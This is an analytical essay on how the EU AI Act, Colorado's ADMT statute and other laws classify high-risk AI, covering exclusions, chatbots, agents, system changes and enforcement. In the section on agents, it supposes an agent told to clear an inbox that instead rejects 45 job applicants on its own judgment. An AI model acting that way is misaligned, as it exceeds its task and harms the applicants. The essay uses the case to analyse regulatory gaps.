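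The exclusion for low-stakes processes goes slightly further because it depends on the effect of the process as well as the software's part in it. For example, if a program sets interview times for 30 shortlisted applicants and nobody checks them, it controls the schedule completely, and an interview plainly relates to a job. But the times normally don't affect who gets hired, and the statute lists "routine scheduling" among its examples of excluded processes. The employer would lose the exclusion if it hired the first suitable person it met, because the applicant in the thirtieth slot might never get an interview. Companies can use the statute's other examples, such as customer-service triage and classroom personalisation, as a similar starting point, but they don't guarantee that the exclusion applies.

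The exclusion for summaries could exempt software that affects decisions. It applies if the system produces no score, ranking, recommendation or "other inference" that materially influences the outcome. Suppose a program summarises a warehouse worker's application and leaves out her forklift licence, which the job requires, so the recruiter rejects her. The summary contains no score or recommendation, so the employer can argue that the exclusion applies. Colorado's attorney general could reply that choosing which facts to include is an inference about what matters. A provider in the EU would face a similar argument, because leaving a fact out of a summary is much like labelling it "less useful".

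Another clause excludes some summarising tools from the definition of ADMT. It covers tools that a person uses "solely" to summarise, translate, draft or route information "for human review of administrative processing", and does not mention material influence. If "of" is a typo for "or", the clause could cover summaries of job applications. Read literally, it may cover only paperwork about administrative processes.

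### Exclusions for activities that are not minor

Colorado's exclusions for advertising, cybersecurity, sanctions compliance and fraud prevention do not depend on material influence, so they are much clearer. They also exempt some decisions with large effects. The advertising exclusion covers "differentiated product recommendations" and search. For example, a bank could show one website visitor a loan at 8 percent and another a loan at 24 percent and describe both as recommendations, even though the second visitor may never learn that the cheaper loan exists.

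The fraud exclusion removes the rights to correct data and to ask for human review, as well as the right to an explanation. Legislators have a good reason to limit explanations, since a detailed one could teach a fraudster how to avoid detection. But the same statute already lets companies withhold information that would compromise fraud-prevention, cybersecurity or anti-money-laundering programmes required by law. A bank could have someone review a wrongly blocked customer's case without revealing how its software works.

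The fraud exclusion covers "activities relating to technologies used for fraud prevention", which leaves it unclear how the law treats systems that also do other things. If one program scores loan applicants for both fraud and ability to repay, the lender might claim the whole program is excluded. The more sensible reading excludes only the fraud check. Legislators were more careful with sanctions compliance and kept facial recognition within the law unless its sole purpose is to confirm someone's identity.

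EU legislators placed some comparable limits inside individual Annex III entries. The credit entry excludes systems used to detect financial fraud, and the entry on remote biometric identification excludes systems that only verify a person's claimed identity. The Commission gives the example of an airport gate that compares a traveller's face with their passport photograph. If the gate also compares the face with a criminal database, the exception no longer applies. A provider that relies on one of these exceptions doesn't need the filter, so it doesn't have to document or register an exemption.

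### Proportionality and self-exemption

The argument for exceptions is that any list of high-risk uses will include some trivial software. Without the filter, the provider of the consulate's scanning program would need the same risk management, documentation and oversight design as the provider of a program that judges whether applicants are lying. Because of the cost, the consulate might keep filing by hand, which would not benefit applicants. The EU's critics mostly accept this argument. The EDPB and EDPS supported reducing administrative burdens and objected to removing the registration duty, not to the filter itself.

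The concern about incentives is well founded, because a provider that wrongly exempts its system may face little penalty. Under the European Commission's *Article 80*, an authority needs "sufficient reason" to doubt a classification before it evaluates the system. If it finds the system high-risk, it orders the provider to comply. The article provides for a fine if the provider misses the deadline or misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

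Suppose compliance costs €50,000 and authorities evaluate 5 percent of exempted systems. Among the wrongly exempted ones, they can prove deliberate avoidance in one case in five, and the fine is €200,000. A provider that wrongly uses the filter and complies when told to can expect to pay:

0.05 × (€50,000 + 0.2 × €200,000) = €4,500

This is less than a tenth of the cost of complying from the start. With these figures, authorities would have to evaluate about 56 percent of exempted systems before honest classification became cheaper. The calculation excludes reputational damage and the cost of rebuilding a product already on sale, both of which could be large. Much higher fines would also change the result, but only if authorities could prove the motive.

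Registration helps authorities identify which systems to look at, but it covers only providers that admit their system is on the Annex III list. A provider can avoid the database by maintaining that its product has no listed purpose, so the software that most needs checking may be missing. Nobody yet knows how many providers will use the filter, or use it wrongly, because the high-risk rules for listed uses start only in December 2027.

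Colorado's statute has no equivalent of the EU's written assessment or database. An employer that decides its software falls under an exclusion does not have to record why or tell anyone, so the attorney general may learn of the software only through a whistleblower or a discrimination complaint.

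## General-purpose models and agents

A definition of high-risk systems based on stated use fits general chatbots poorly. The provider of a CV-ranking program knows before selling it which entry on the EU's high-risk list applies, but a chatbot's provider does not, because customers may use the chatbot to write a birthday speech, fix a spreadsheet or rank job applicants. If the stated use is "anything", the definition could cover every chatbot or none.

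The EU and Colorado both look at how a company presents its product. The European Commission wants vague presentation to count against the company, while Colorado lets the company leave the law's scope with a usage policy and careful marketing.

### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

The AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, including the specific context and conditions. The evidence for this is the provider's instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. The Act separately defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the European Commission describes as use that is by definition outside the intended purpose.

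Under the EU AI Act, a system's intended purpose determines whether it is high-risk. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that foreseeable misuse matters afterwards, because the provider of a high-risk system must assess the risks of that misuse. Read literally, the Act therefore never classifies a system as high-risk just because people will predictably misuse it.

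Even the intended purpose of a chatbot is hard to state. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, argues that ChatGPT's purpose may include answering questions, automating work and comforting people. Its core technical function, generating text from prompts, is easy to specify but appears on no high-risk list. The roles people give it, such as "virtual therapist", affect them far more, and Ferrario wants providers to document these roles too.

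### Paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines

Paragraph 12 of the Commission's draft guidelines would close much of this gap. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat the system's intended purpose as including those uses, and the system would therefore be high-risk. This applies particularly where the system's capabilities make high-risk uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

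Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's overall presentation promotes that use. For example, if a company's terms prohibit use in recruitment but its website shows a manager asking the chatbot to find the best five applicants, the exclusion fails. To rely on it, the company would have to remove the example and describe the limit clearly and concretely in all its materials. The case is harder if the company's website advertises help "with any task at work". The company has not stated the limit consistently, but it could argue that the slogan does not promote any particular use.

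Providers may also challenge paragraph 12. The Act defines intended purpose by what the provider has specified, so a provider could argue that it hasn't specified a use it never mentions, and that the Commission is relabelling foreseeable misuse as intended purpose. The Commission's best answer is that a company that advertises its product for every use has specified every use, but this is less convincing when the company says little about its product. The guidelines are not binding, so the Court of Justice may have to decide. The Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026).

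Most providers will presumably write consistent exclusions, because otherwise they would have to meet the high-risk requirements for uses as different as exam grading and asylum decisions. That leaves open what happens when customers ignore those exclusions.

### Colorado's exclusion for conversational tools

Colorado's 2026 statute excludes some conversational tools from its definition of automated decision-making technology (ADMT). The exclusion covers technology that communicates with consumers in ordinary language to give information, make recommendations, answer questions or generate other content. Under the Colorado General Assembly's text, two conditions apply:

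- nobody contracts, advertises, markets, configures or intends the tool for use in a consequential decision
- an acceptable use policy prohibits using its content in such a decision

The company with the recruitment example on its website would fail the first condition, so Colorado and the EU agree in that case. If a maker advertises a chatbot for "any task at work" but prohibits consequential decisions in its usage policy, Colorado would probably exclude the chatbot, while paragraph 12 would probably make it high-risk. Colorado also doesn't require the maker to enforce the policy or to make the chatbot refuse requests for such decisions.

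### A landlord asks a chatbot to rank tenants

Suppose that in 2028 a landlord with 40 flats receives 12 applications for one of them. She pastes the applications into a general-purpose chatbot, asks it to rank the applicants by how likely they are to pay rent on time, and offers the flat to the top-ranked applicant.

In the EU, the ranking is a high-risk use if predicting rent payments counts as assessing creditworthiness. In that case, paragraph 12 makes the chatbot high-risk too if its provider advertised it for everything and set no consistent limits. The company then has the provider's duties, and the landlord has the deployer's, such as assigning a competent person to oversee the system.

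If the company consistently excluded credit assessment, the chatbot was not high-risk when she opened it. Article 25 of the Act may then transfer the provider's duties to her. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* and its draft guidelines, another party becomes the provider if it does one of three things:

- puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system
- substantially modifies a high-risk system that stays high-risk
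- changes the intended purpose of a system not classified as high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk

The third rule expressly includes general-purpose systems. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, gives a clear case: a company builds a recruiting tool that sends CVs to a chatbot with a prepared prompt and returns a ranked shortlist. That company becomes a provider, even though it has not altered the chatbot technically. Schnurr finds it less clear what happens when HR staff use a general assistant to summarise CVs or compare candidates. A low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers, which could contradict the Act's aim of proportionate regulation. (Apple and Microsoft are among the companies that gave support or input to the series in which Schnurr's paper appeared.)

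The landlord falls between these cases, because she asks for a ranking but builds nothing. She can argue that the provider's documents define the system's intended purpose, and that her question doesn't change them. On that view, she has misused the chatbot without modifying its purpose, and nobody has high-risk duties. An authority could answer that she gave the system a new purpose by using it to assess tenants.

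If the authority is right, the landlord must document and assess a product whose workings she does not know. The European Union's 2026 amendments excuse the original provider from explaining known failure modes or otherwise helping her if it "clearly specified" that its system must not become high-risk. The exclusion that kept the chatbot out of the high-risk class would probably also excuse its provider from helping her.

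Colorado's law covers decisions about residential leases, regardless of what the ranking predicts. If the chatbot meets both conditions of the conversational exclusion, it is not automated decision-making technology (ADMT) and neither party has duties, even though the landlord broke the usage policy. But the first condition refers to use intended "by a person", not by the developer, and the landlord intended this use. On that reading, her conduct brings the chatbot back under the law.

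Under that reading, the exclusion would exclude almost nothing. Anyone who deliberately uses a chatbot for a consequential decision intends that use, and the law doesn't cover a chatbot that nobody uses that way. A court might therefore read "a person" to mean only the companies that supply the tool. The landlord would still have to show that the chatbot communicates with "consumers", which is doubtful when she is using it to run a business. The attorney general can settle the matter by issuing rules.

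If the landlord counts as a deployer, she must notify the applicants and explain the chatbot's role to those she rejects. She would have little to tell them about how it works. The chatbot company must give her documentation only if it marketed, configured, contracted, sold or licensed the tool for such decisions. She is probably not a developer, because typing a prompt does not deliberately change the tool. Even if she saved her instructions as a custom assistant, the statute exempts people who develop ADMT only for internal use.

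| Situation | Who has duties in the EU | Who has duties in Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| The company advertises the chatbot for everything and sets no limits | The company as provider; the landlord as deployer | The landlord as deployer; probably not the company |
| The company excludes such uses in all its materials | Nobody, or the landlord as provider | Nobody, or the landlord as deployer |
| A software firm builds a tenant-ranking product on the chatbot and sells it to her | The firm as provider; the landlord as deployer | The firm as developer; the landlord as deployer |

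### When an agent is high-risk

An AI agent plans its own steps towards a goal and uses tools such as email, databases and payment systems, with little human involvement. The AI Act does not define "agent". Nannini and colleagues conclude that agents meet the Act's definition of an AI system, but that their risk class depends on the domain they work in, not on how they are built. An agent that screens CVs is high-risk, while one of the same design that summarises meeting notes is subject only to transparency duties.

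Nannini and colleagues sort common agents into nine categories. Recruitment agents are high-risk, as are clinical agents that qualify as medical devices. Finance agents are high-risk if they assess creditworthiness, and IT agents if they manage critical infrastructure. Agents that write code, run marketing campaigns, do research or manage someone's email are usually not high-risk, although other laws, such as the GDPR, often apply to them. The developer of the underlying model may have separate duties.

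Many agents with large effects therefore fall outside the high-risk rules. A coding agent could put faulty software on a retailer's live website and stop thousands of orders, and an accounting agent could pay a forged invoice for €200,000, but neither use is on the list. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a small office shop. A later version at the *Wall Street Journal* lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. The losses were trivial, but an agent that did the purchasing for a supermarket chain would also fall outside the rules, because running a shop is not a listed use.

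An agent can also end up in a listed use that nobody chose for it. Suppose an office manager tells an agent to clear a crowded inbox. The agent finds 60 job applications, judges 45 weak and sends rejections. Schnurr argues that Article 25 is badly suited to such cases because the purpose emerges from the agent's behaviour, not from anyone's decision to deploy it for recruitment. Paragraph 12 would make the agent high-risk if its provider sold it for any office task without limits. If the provider had consistently excluded recruitment, it could argue that the agent was never meant for recruitment, and the employer could argue that it never changed the agent's purpose.

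Colorado's exclusion for conversational tools would be harder to use here because it covers tools that give information and generate content, and an agent that rejects applicants does more than that. The employer would probably be a deployer. It had to notify applicants before the agent influenced any decision, but it could not do so without knowing that the agent would make one.

According to Nannini and colleagues, companies that sell general agent platforms can either exclude high-risk uses both by contract and by technical means, or build to the most demanding standard that foreseeable uses would require. Technical limits matter more for agents than for chatbots, because without them an agent could still open job applications even if the employer's contract prohibits using it for recruitment.

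### When a changing system becomes a new one

A high-risk classification and the tests that follow it apply to a system as it was when assessed. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act assumes systems have clear boundaries and fairly stable risks, and that agents make both assumptions less reliable. The Act deals with change through the concept of "substantial modification", a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its first conformity assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Recital 128 treats the modified system as a new system that needs a new assessment.

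Ordinary maintenance can raise the question of whether a change is substantial. Schnurr considers an employer that bought a program to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The employer might start using it for every vacancy, retrain it regularly on the latest year's applications, or lower the shortlist cut-off in the settings. The vendor might replace the underlying model with a newer one. Each change could alter who gets an interview, but whether it is substantial depends heavily on what the first assessment anticipated. Providers can therefore choose how broadly to define that assessment. A general chatbot outside the high-risk class has no such assessment to compare changes with.

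A system's behaviour can also change without anyone modifying it. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one vendor's program to score patients' risk before surgery and another vendor's to monitor them afterwards. The monitoring program uses the risk scores to set its alarm thresholds. The first vendor releases a planned update that improves accuracy for elderly patients but shifts the scores, which may make the alarms less reliable. The risk to patients has changed, even though there may have been no substantial modification to either program.

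Nannini and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change in agents. Choosing among documented tools, or using information from the current session, is not a substantial modification if the provider anticipated and tested it. Learning that alters the model's weights after release may be a substantial modification. The hardest cases are agents that combine tools in new ways or build up memories that gradually change what they do.

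Such drift can be hard to distinguish from chance. Suppose a hiring agent shortlisted 60 percent of applicants in tests but only 54 of the first 100 in real use. With 100 applicants, the standard deviation of the shortlisted share is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 4.9 percentage points, so a six-point drop could easily be chance. With 2,500 applicants, the standard deviation would be about 1 point, and the same drop would almost certainly reflect a real change, though the change might be in the applicants rather than the agent. A small employer may never have enough applicants to detect a drop of this size.

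Nannini and colleagues recommend saving regular snapshots of an agent's tools, memory and rules, and reassessing the agent when its behaviour passes a set threshold. They conclude that a provider that cannot trace a high-risk agent's drift cannot lawfully sell it in the EU. Because of the postponement, this conclusion will matter for listed uses from December 2027.

Ferrario proposes a more general test. A system remains the same if it keeps its function, its set of commitments on matters such as accuracy and fairness, and its overall performance on them. The main example is a hospital triage program that its provider retrains overnight for about a month during an epidemic, while adding new fairness constraints and a new kind of explanation. Accuracy stays stable, so the provider insists that nothing important has changed. Under the test, it is no longer the same system unless the provider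 had planned for these changes.

Ferrario's test makes the reasons for a decision easier to check, but the overall level could hide a serious decline. If that level were a simple average of accuracy and fairness scores, it would stay the same when fairness fell from 90 to 80 and accuracy rose from 85 to 95. The Act's own test is stricter on this point, because a change that affects compliance with any one requirement can be substantial.

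The same provider has licensed the triage program to twelve institutions. If an authority finds a fault at one hospital, it has to know whether the copies count as one system and whether the other eleven must act. Ferrario finds no criterion in the Act for deciding whether copies are one system when they are not part of a regulated product. The question became more important in 2026, because the amended rules let a provider keep selling units of an old system without new duties if they are of the "same type and model" and the design is unchanged. That phrase makes sense for lifts, but its meaning is much less clear for agents that start out identical and then build up different memories in different offices.

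Colorado's law largely avoids the problem because it applies to each decision separately, regardless of what the program was like before. Developers must tell deployers about updates likely to materially affect the program's outputs, but no update requires a new assessment.

### Stated purpose or actual capability

The case for classifying systems by stated purpose is that a provider can apply the test before selling anything, and that the high-risk duties then apply to a specific task. A provider can measure how accurately a program predicts missed rent payments, but not how accurate a chatbot is at everything. If the test were capability alone, almost any good chatbot would be high-risk, since it can rank tenants, grade essays and assess asylum claims. A company whose customers only draft emails would bear the same compliance costs as one whose customers screen applicants.

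The argument for classifying systems by capability or use is that the harm does not depend on the provider's documents. An applicant who loses a flat because of a bad ranking is no better off if the terms of service prohibited using the software to rank applicants. A test based on stated purpose also lets the company with the most control over the software avoid the law through how it words that purpose. The test works worst for agents, whose actions may not match anyone's stated purpose.

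Colorado's statute partly combines the two approaches. A developer's duties depend mainly on how it markets or configures the product, while a deployer's duties depend on how it uses the product. This is fair to developers, but when a landlord misuses a chatbot, only the landlord has duties, and the landlord cannot change how the chatbot works.

EU legislators tried another combination in 2026, when they banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban on selling such systems applies if they are intended to make these images. It also applies if a system's design makes the images a foreseeable and reproducible result without significant technical changes, and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. A disclaimer is not enough to avoid the ban. Users break it only if they use a system to make such images.

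The same approach would be harder to apply to high-risk uses. A filter can often recognise a sexual image, but it may not be able to distinguish a request to rank tenants in a table from a request to rank football clubs. A chatbot that refused all requests to rank people would also refuse to help a teacher list pupils by height. Agents may be easier to restrict, because a provider can block their access to recruitment or tenant-screening systems, and an authority can test whether the block works.

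## Who decides doubtful cases, and what unclear terms cost

The landlord who asks a chatbot to rank her tenants cannot tell from the text of either law whether she has any duties. Legislators choose who decides this and when. They can settle it in the statute, leave it to a regulator to settle before the duties start, or leave it to a court to settle after an applicant has lost the flat. Unclear terms also contributed to the EU's postponement of its high-risk rules and Colorado's repeal of its 2024 act, both in 2026, but less than companies' complaints suggest.

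### Rules and standards

A rule sets out in advance exactly what the law requires, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour. A standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, leaves a judge to decide afterwards what counted as excessive. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) compares the costs of the two. Rules cost more to write, because officials have to study the problem before any case comes up. Standards cost more to use, because each company has to predict what a court will decide, and the court then has to determine what the standard requires.

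How often people need the answer usually tips the balance. Suppose a state wants to say how much a hiring program must contribute to a decision before the law applies. A precise rule costs $1.2 million in studies, hearings and drafting, after which each employer needs $400 of legal advice to apply it. A standard costs only $200,000 to write, but each employer then needs a legal opinion costing $2,900. The rule is cheaper once the number of employers exceeds:

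(1,200,000 − 200,000) / (2,900 − 400) = 400

For 50 employers, the standard is cheaper, at a total of $345,000 compared with $1.22 million for the rule. For 10,000 employers, the rule is cheaper, at $5.2 million compared with $29.2 million for the standard.

Whether a rule or a standard costs less depends largely on how often the same kind of case recurs. If 10,000 employers use ranking programs in 10,000 different ways, officials writing a rule would have to foresee situations that may arise only once, so a standard may be cheaper. A standard also becomes more like a rule once a court has interpreted it, because later companies can read the judgment instead of paying for a prediction. The example assumes that no court ever interprets the standard, but in practice the standard's cost depends partly on how soon the first judgment arrives.

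The choice affects behaviour as well as legal bills. If companies can find out cheaply what the law requires, more of them will check and more will comply. Many small employers would guess rather than pay $2,900 for a legal opinion.

A detailed law can still be a standard rather than a rule. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) separates how finely a law distinguishes between cases from when it gets its content. Article 7 of the EU AI Act lists eleven criteria for adding a high-risk use, but it works as a standard because nobody knows how the Commission will weigh them until it does. The threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in Illinois's frontier statute is a rule, although it is a single number.

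On this reasoning, hiring laws should rely more on rules than frontier laws do, because they apply to thousands of employers rather than a handful of developers. Legislators have often done the reverse. Colorado's duties depend on whether software "materially influences" a decision, while a frontier developer can check its training records to see whether it has passed the computation threshold. This is probably because a computation threshold was easy to write, and nobody has an equally simple number for how much software influences a recruiter.

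### Who can settle a doubtful case

| Who decides | Form of the answer | Legal force | When a company gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Guidelines with worked examples | Not binding | Before the duties start, if the Commission is on time |
| European Commission | Delegated acts, which amend parts of the AI Act | Binding, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Whenever the Commission acts |
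| Court of Justice of the EU | Judgment on a question from a national court | Binding | Usually years after the dispute began |
| Colorado's attorney general | Rules, after public comment | Binding | Before or after the duties start |
| South Korea's science ministry | Confirmation for one system, on request | An official answer about that system | Before launch, if the company asks early |

The Commission's guidelines are not binding, but they carry weight in practice. Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow them (*EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*), and Secure Privacy advises companies that disagree with them to keep a written record of their reasons. A vendor that relies on a favourable example in the guidelines still takes a risk, because the Court of Justice can reject the Commission's reading. Such a ruling may take years. The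 GDPR applied from May 2018, but the Court's SCHUFA judgment on credit scores came in December 2023.

The Commission can use delegated acts to add a use to Annex III, but not to tell one vendor whether its product falls under an existing entry. The 2026 amendments gave the Commission more delegated acts to write. The European Union's regulation requires it to add AI requirements to the machinery rules through delegated acts that apply by 2 August 2028. If the Commission is late, AI in industrial robots could be left without the safeguards that legislators meant to move from the AI Act to the machinery rules.

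Authorities in different member states may also classify the same recruitment program differently until the court decides. The amendments reduce this problem for AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or on one from the same corporate group. The Commission's AI Office now has exclusive power over these systems, with some exceptions, so a chatbot built this way has one supervisor instead of 27. But if the company disputes how the draft guidelines treat chatbots advertised for every use, the Commission, which wrote the guidelines, will also decide whether to act against it. The company would have to go to court for an independent answer.

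South Korea offers the most direct help to a company in doubt. Under the AI Basic Act, a company must check in advance whether its system is high-impact, and it can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm the result. A Korean vendor of tenant-screening software, which the Act does not mention, could therefore get an answer before its first sale. But officials have to examine products one at a time. If 5,000 companies asked and each request took one official two working days, the ministry would need about 45 people working full-time for a year. The procedure also does nothing about companies that never ask or that describe their products misleadingly.

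### Canada's undefined "high-impact system"

Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which the government introduced in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, left the whole definition of a "high-impact system" to regulations that did not yet exist. The bill placed its main duties on those responsible for such systems, so Members of Parliament were voting on duties and fines without knowing whether they would apply to spam filters, hiring software or both.

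This differs from a standard because companies would have had a rule to follow before the duties started. But legislators and the public could not judge whether the duties were proportionate without knowing which systems they would apply to. After much criticism, the responsible minister, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed seven classes of high-impact system in late 2023, including systems used in employment, health care, policing and the moderation of online content.

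The bill died in January 2025 because Parliament's session ended when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation. The missing definition probably contributed by delaying the bill, but the same bill also contained a disputed rewrite of Canada's privacy law.

### The EU's late guidelines and standards

The AI Act required the European Commission to publish guidelines on high-risk classification by 2 February 2026 (datalawgy, 2026, *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*), six months before the rules for listed uses were then due to start. The Commission published only a draft, on 19 May, and then extended the consultation to 23 July. Without a postponement, companies would have had ten days between the end of the consultation and the start of their duties. As of early December, the Commission appears not to have published a final version.

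Technical standards came even later. They tell a provider how to meet a duty, such as how to run a quality management system, and a provider that follows an officially published standard is presumed to comply. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Commission requested the standards from the European standards bodies in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed both that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

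EU legislators gave these delays and the slow appointment of national authorities as their main reasons for the postponement. Neither reason has much to do with vague definitions. Vendors would have learned from the guidelines whether the law applies, but a vendor that is certain its CV-ranking program is high-risk still needs the standards to know how accurate the program must be and how to document it.

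The missing guidelines also cannot explain why the Commission proposed the delay, because it did so on 19 November 2025, more than two months before it missed its own deadline for them. Their absence may have made the delay easier for Parliament and the Council to accept.

Legislators did find one definition, the original one for "safety component", too unclear for providers to apply. But they could have rewritten it without postponing anything.

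In July 2025, executives of more than 40 European businesses, including Airbus and ASML, had also publicly asked for a two-year pause, complaining of unclear and overlapping rules. Their complaint is hard to interpret because a company that finds a law too expensive also has reason to call it unclear. Clearer wording would be enough for a company that only wanted clarity, but a pause would also save money for one that already knows what the law requires.

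The Commission wanted the start date to depend on when standards and other support were ready. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the final text uses fixed dates instead. Companies can now plan for 2 December 2027, but legislators are again relying on standards being ready in time, which they were not for the original date. If the remaining standards are late again, the duties will start without them or the EU will have to postpone once more. Each postponement also increases the number of older systems that may never come under the rules.

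### Colorado's repeal and the xAI lawsuit

In June 2024, within a month of the signing of Colorado's act, Governor Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, announced that they wanted to revise it. The following May, Polis and Weiser joined members of Congress and Denver's mayor in asking for a delay until January 2027. Legislators postponed it only to 30 June 2026, without changing its terms. These dates come from xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which, as a plaintiff's filing, presents the events as admissions that the act was flawed.

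xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, filed that complaint against Weiser in Denver's federal court on 9 April 2026. The US Department of Justice joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk’s xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026). Three days later a magistrate judge granted a joint request to stay enforcement. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes the agreement as a promise not to enforce the act against xAI until the court had ruled on a motion for an injunction. Polis then signed the replacement on 14 May. The court had decided none of xAI's constitutional claims by then, so the episode does not show that the act was unconstitutional.

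xAI's lawsuit continued after Colorado replaced the law it challenged. *xAI v. Weiser* (Gibson, 2026) listed the case as ongoing on 1 June, and *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that it was continuing in October. HR Dive (2026) reported that xAI would have 28 days after Colorado adopted new rules or a new law to seek an injunction or amend its complaint. Counting from the day Polis signed the replacement, that period ended on 11 June. Courts normally dismiss a challenge to a repealed law as moot, so xAI would need to challenge the new statute to continue the case.

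Mills also describes enforcement as suspended, which could mislead employers. The stay that Gibson describes concerned the 2024 act. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), writing in *A view from DC* on 20 November, still gave 1 January 2027 as the deadline for companies to comply with the new act.

### The definitions xAI attacked

xAI devotes about four of its complaint's 75 pages to vagueness. Its other arguments concern free speech, interstate commerce and equal protection. Most of the terms it calls vague determined who had duties under the act or what harm the act covered.

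| Term in the 2024 act | xAI's objection | Colorado's best reply |
|---|---|---|
| "Algorithmic discrimination" | Who must perceive a "perceived" trait? How do unlawful "treatment" and "impact" differ? | Anti-discrimination law already uses these concepts |
| "Historical discrimination" | How far back does it go, and which groups count? | The term appeared only in an exception for efforts to redress it |
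| "High-risk" system and "substantial factor" | "Any use" of AI content as a basis for a decision covers almost everything | A broad term can still be clear |
| "Reasonable care" and "reasonably foreseeable" | The act defined neither | Negligence law has long used both |
| "High-level" summaries and a "credible report" | How much detail, and how many complaints? | The attorney general could have answered by rule |

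xAI's objection to "substantial factor" is really that the act was over-inclusive. If almost every use of AI in a consequential decision counted, companies could easily tell that they were covered, however much they disliked it. The question about "historical discrimination" is harder to answer, because a developer that relied on the exception had no way of knowing whether its reasons qualified.

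Under the US Constitution's guarantee of due process, a court can strike down a law for vagueness if an ordinary person could not tell what it requires, or if it gives officials so little guidance that they can enforce it arbitrarily. xAI made both arguments, and objected in particular that the attorney general alone would write the rules and choose whom to sue.

Courts tolerate more unclear wording in civil rules for businesses. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld a local law that required shops to have a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. The Court reasoned that businesses can read a law before they act and ask officials what it means, and that an unclear civil law does less damage than an unclear criminal one. Courts are stricter where a law threatens free speech, which helps explain why xAI presents Grok's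 answers as the company's own speech.

xAI undercut its attack on "high-risk" when it explained why it was entitled to sue. To show that the act affected it, the company stated that Grok *was* a high-risk system, because customers use it in consequential decisions. A company that classifies its own product with such confidence will struggle to persuade a judge that nobody could. Under *Flipside*, a business whose conduct a law clearly covers cannot complain that the law is vague for others. The Supreme Court weakened this principle in *Johnson v. United States* (2015), where it held that a few clear cases do not save a vague criminal sentencing law. Even so, the vagueness claim against "high-risk" looks weak unless the court accepts the argument about speech.

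### What an enforcer has to prove

Unclear terms can also protect companies, because in a civil case the enforcer has to persuade the court that the law applies. Suppose Colorado's attorney general sues an employer for failing to explain a rejection. The state must show that the software is automated decision-making technology (ADMT), that the decision was consequential, that the output materially influenced it, and that the employer gave no proper explanation. If the chances of proving these four points are 95, 90, 60 and 90 percent, and they are independent, the chance of proving them all is:

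0.95 × 0.90 × 0.60 × 0.90 ≈ 46 percent

The doubtful point, material influence, lowers the state's chance of winning more than the other points do. If a clearer rule raised the chance of proving it from 60 to 90 percent, the state's overall chance would rise to about 69 percent. An office with few lawyers will tend to avoid the weaker case, so the court never interprets the term, and the next case is just as doubtful.

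### The attorney general's draft rules

In August 2026, Colorado Attorney General Phil Weiser's office set out to clarify "materially influence". The statute disregards an output that is only a "de minimis" factor, and the office asked for comments on two definitions of "de minimis". The Taiwanese news report *科羅拉多州將辦AI監管聽證會 聚焦就業工具與隱私保護* (林, 2026) gives both definitions.

Under the definition with the lower threshold, a factor is de minimis only if it is negligible, trivial or incidental, not merely because other factors matter more. The rules would presume material influence if the output relates to the person, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the decision agrees with it. An employer could rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that the recruiter recorded an independent judgment before seeing the output.

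The other definition sets a higher threshold. Under it, a factor could be de minimis if independent factors played a significantly greater role. The employer would have to show that someone with the necessary authority and expertise independently reviewed the substantive information, and that the result fits that information.

The presumption would settle one of the doubtful cases in the earlier hiring example, where a recruiter sees the software's ranking but reads all 400 applications and hires five people. Suppose the ranking places 380 people outside its top 20 and has no effect on the recruiter. The recruiter rejects 395 of the 400 applicants, so on average about 375 of those 380 will be rejected anyway. The presumption would treat all 375 rejections as influenced by the software, because most applicants for any job are rejected.

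That makes the presumption over-inclusive, but an employer can easily avoid it by hiding the ranking until the recruiter has recorded a view of each application. The recruiter then forms a first judgment without the software's influence, and an investigator can check the records. The higher threshold avoids false presumptions but leaves the meaning of "significantly greater" open to dispute. For a law that applies to thousands of employers, the lower threshold looks better on Kaplow's reasoning, because checking records is easier than determining how much the software influenced a decision.

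The office published an interim draft on 6 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argued on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the draft's presumption of material influence went beyond the statute. The Chamber also wanted the duties to start at least twelve months after the final version, or in stages. At a hearing on 26 October, other business groups also asked for more time to comply, Law360 reported in *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. Consumer groups, including the privacy organisation EPIC, asked for stronger rules.

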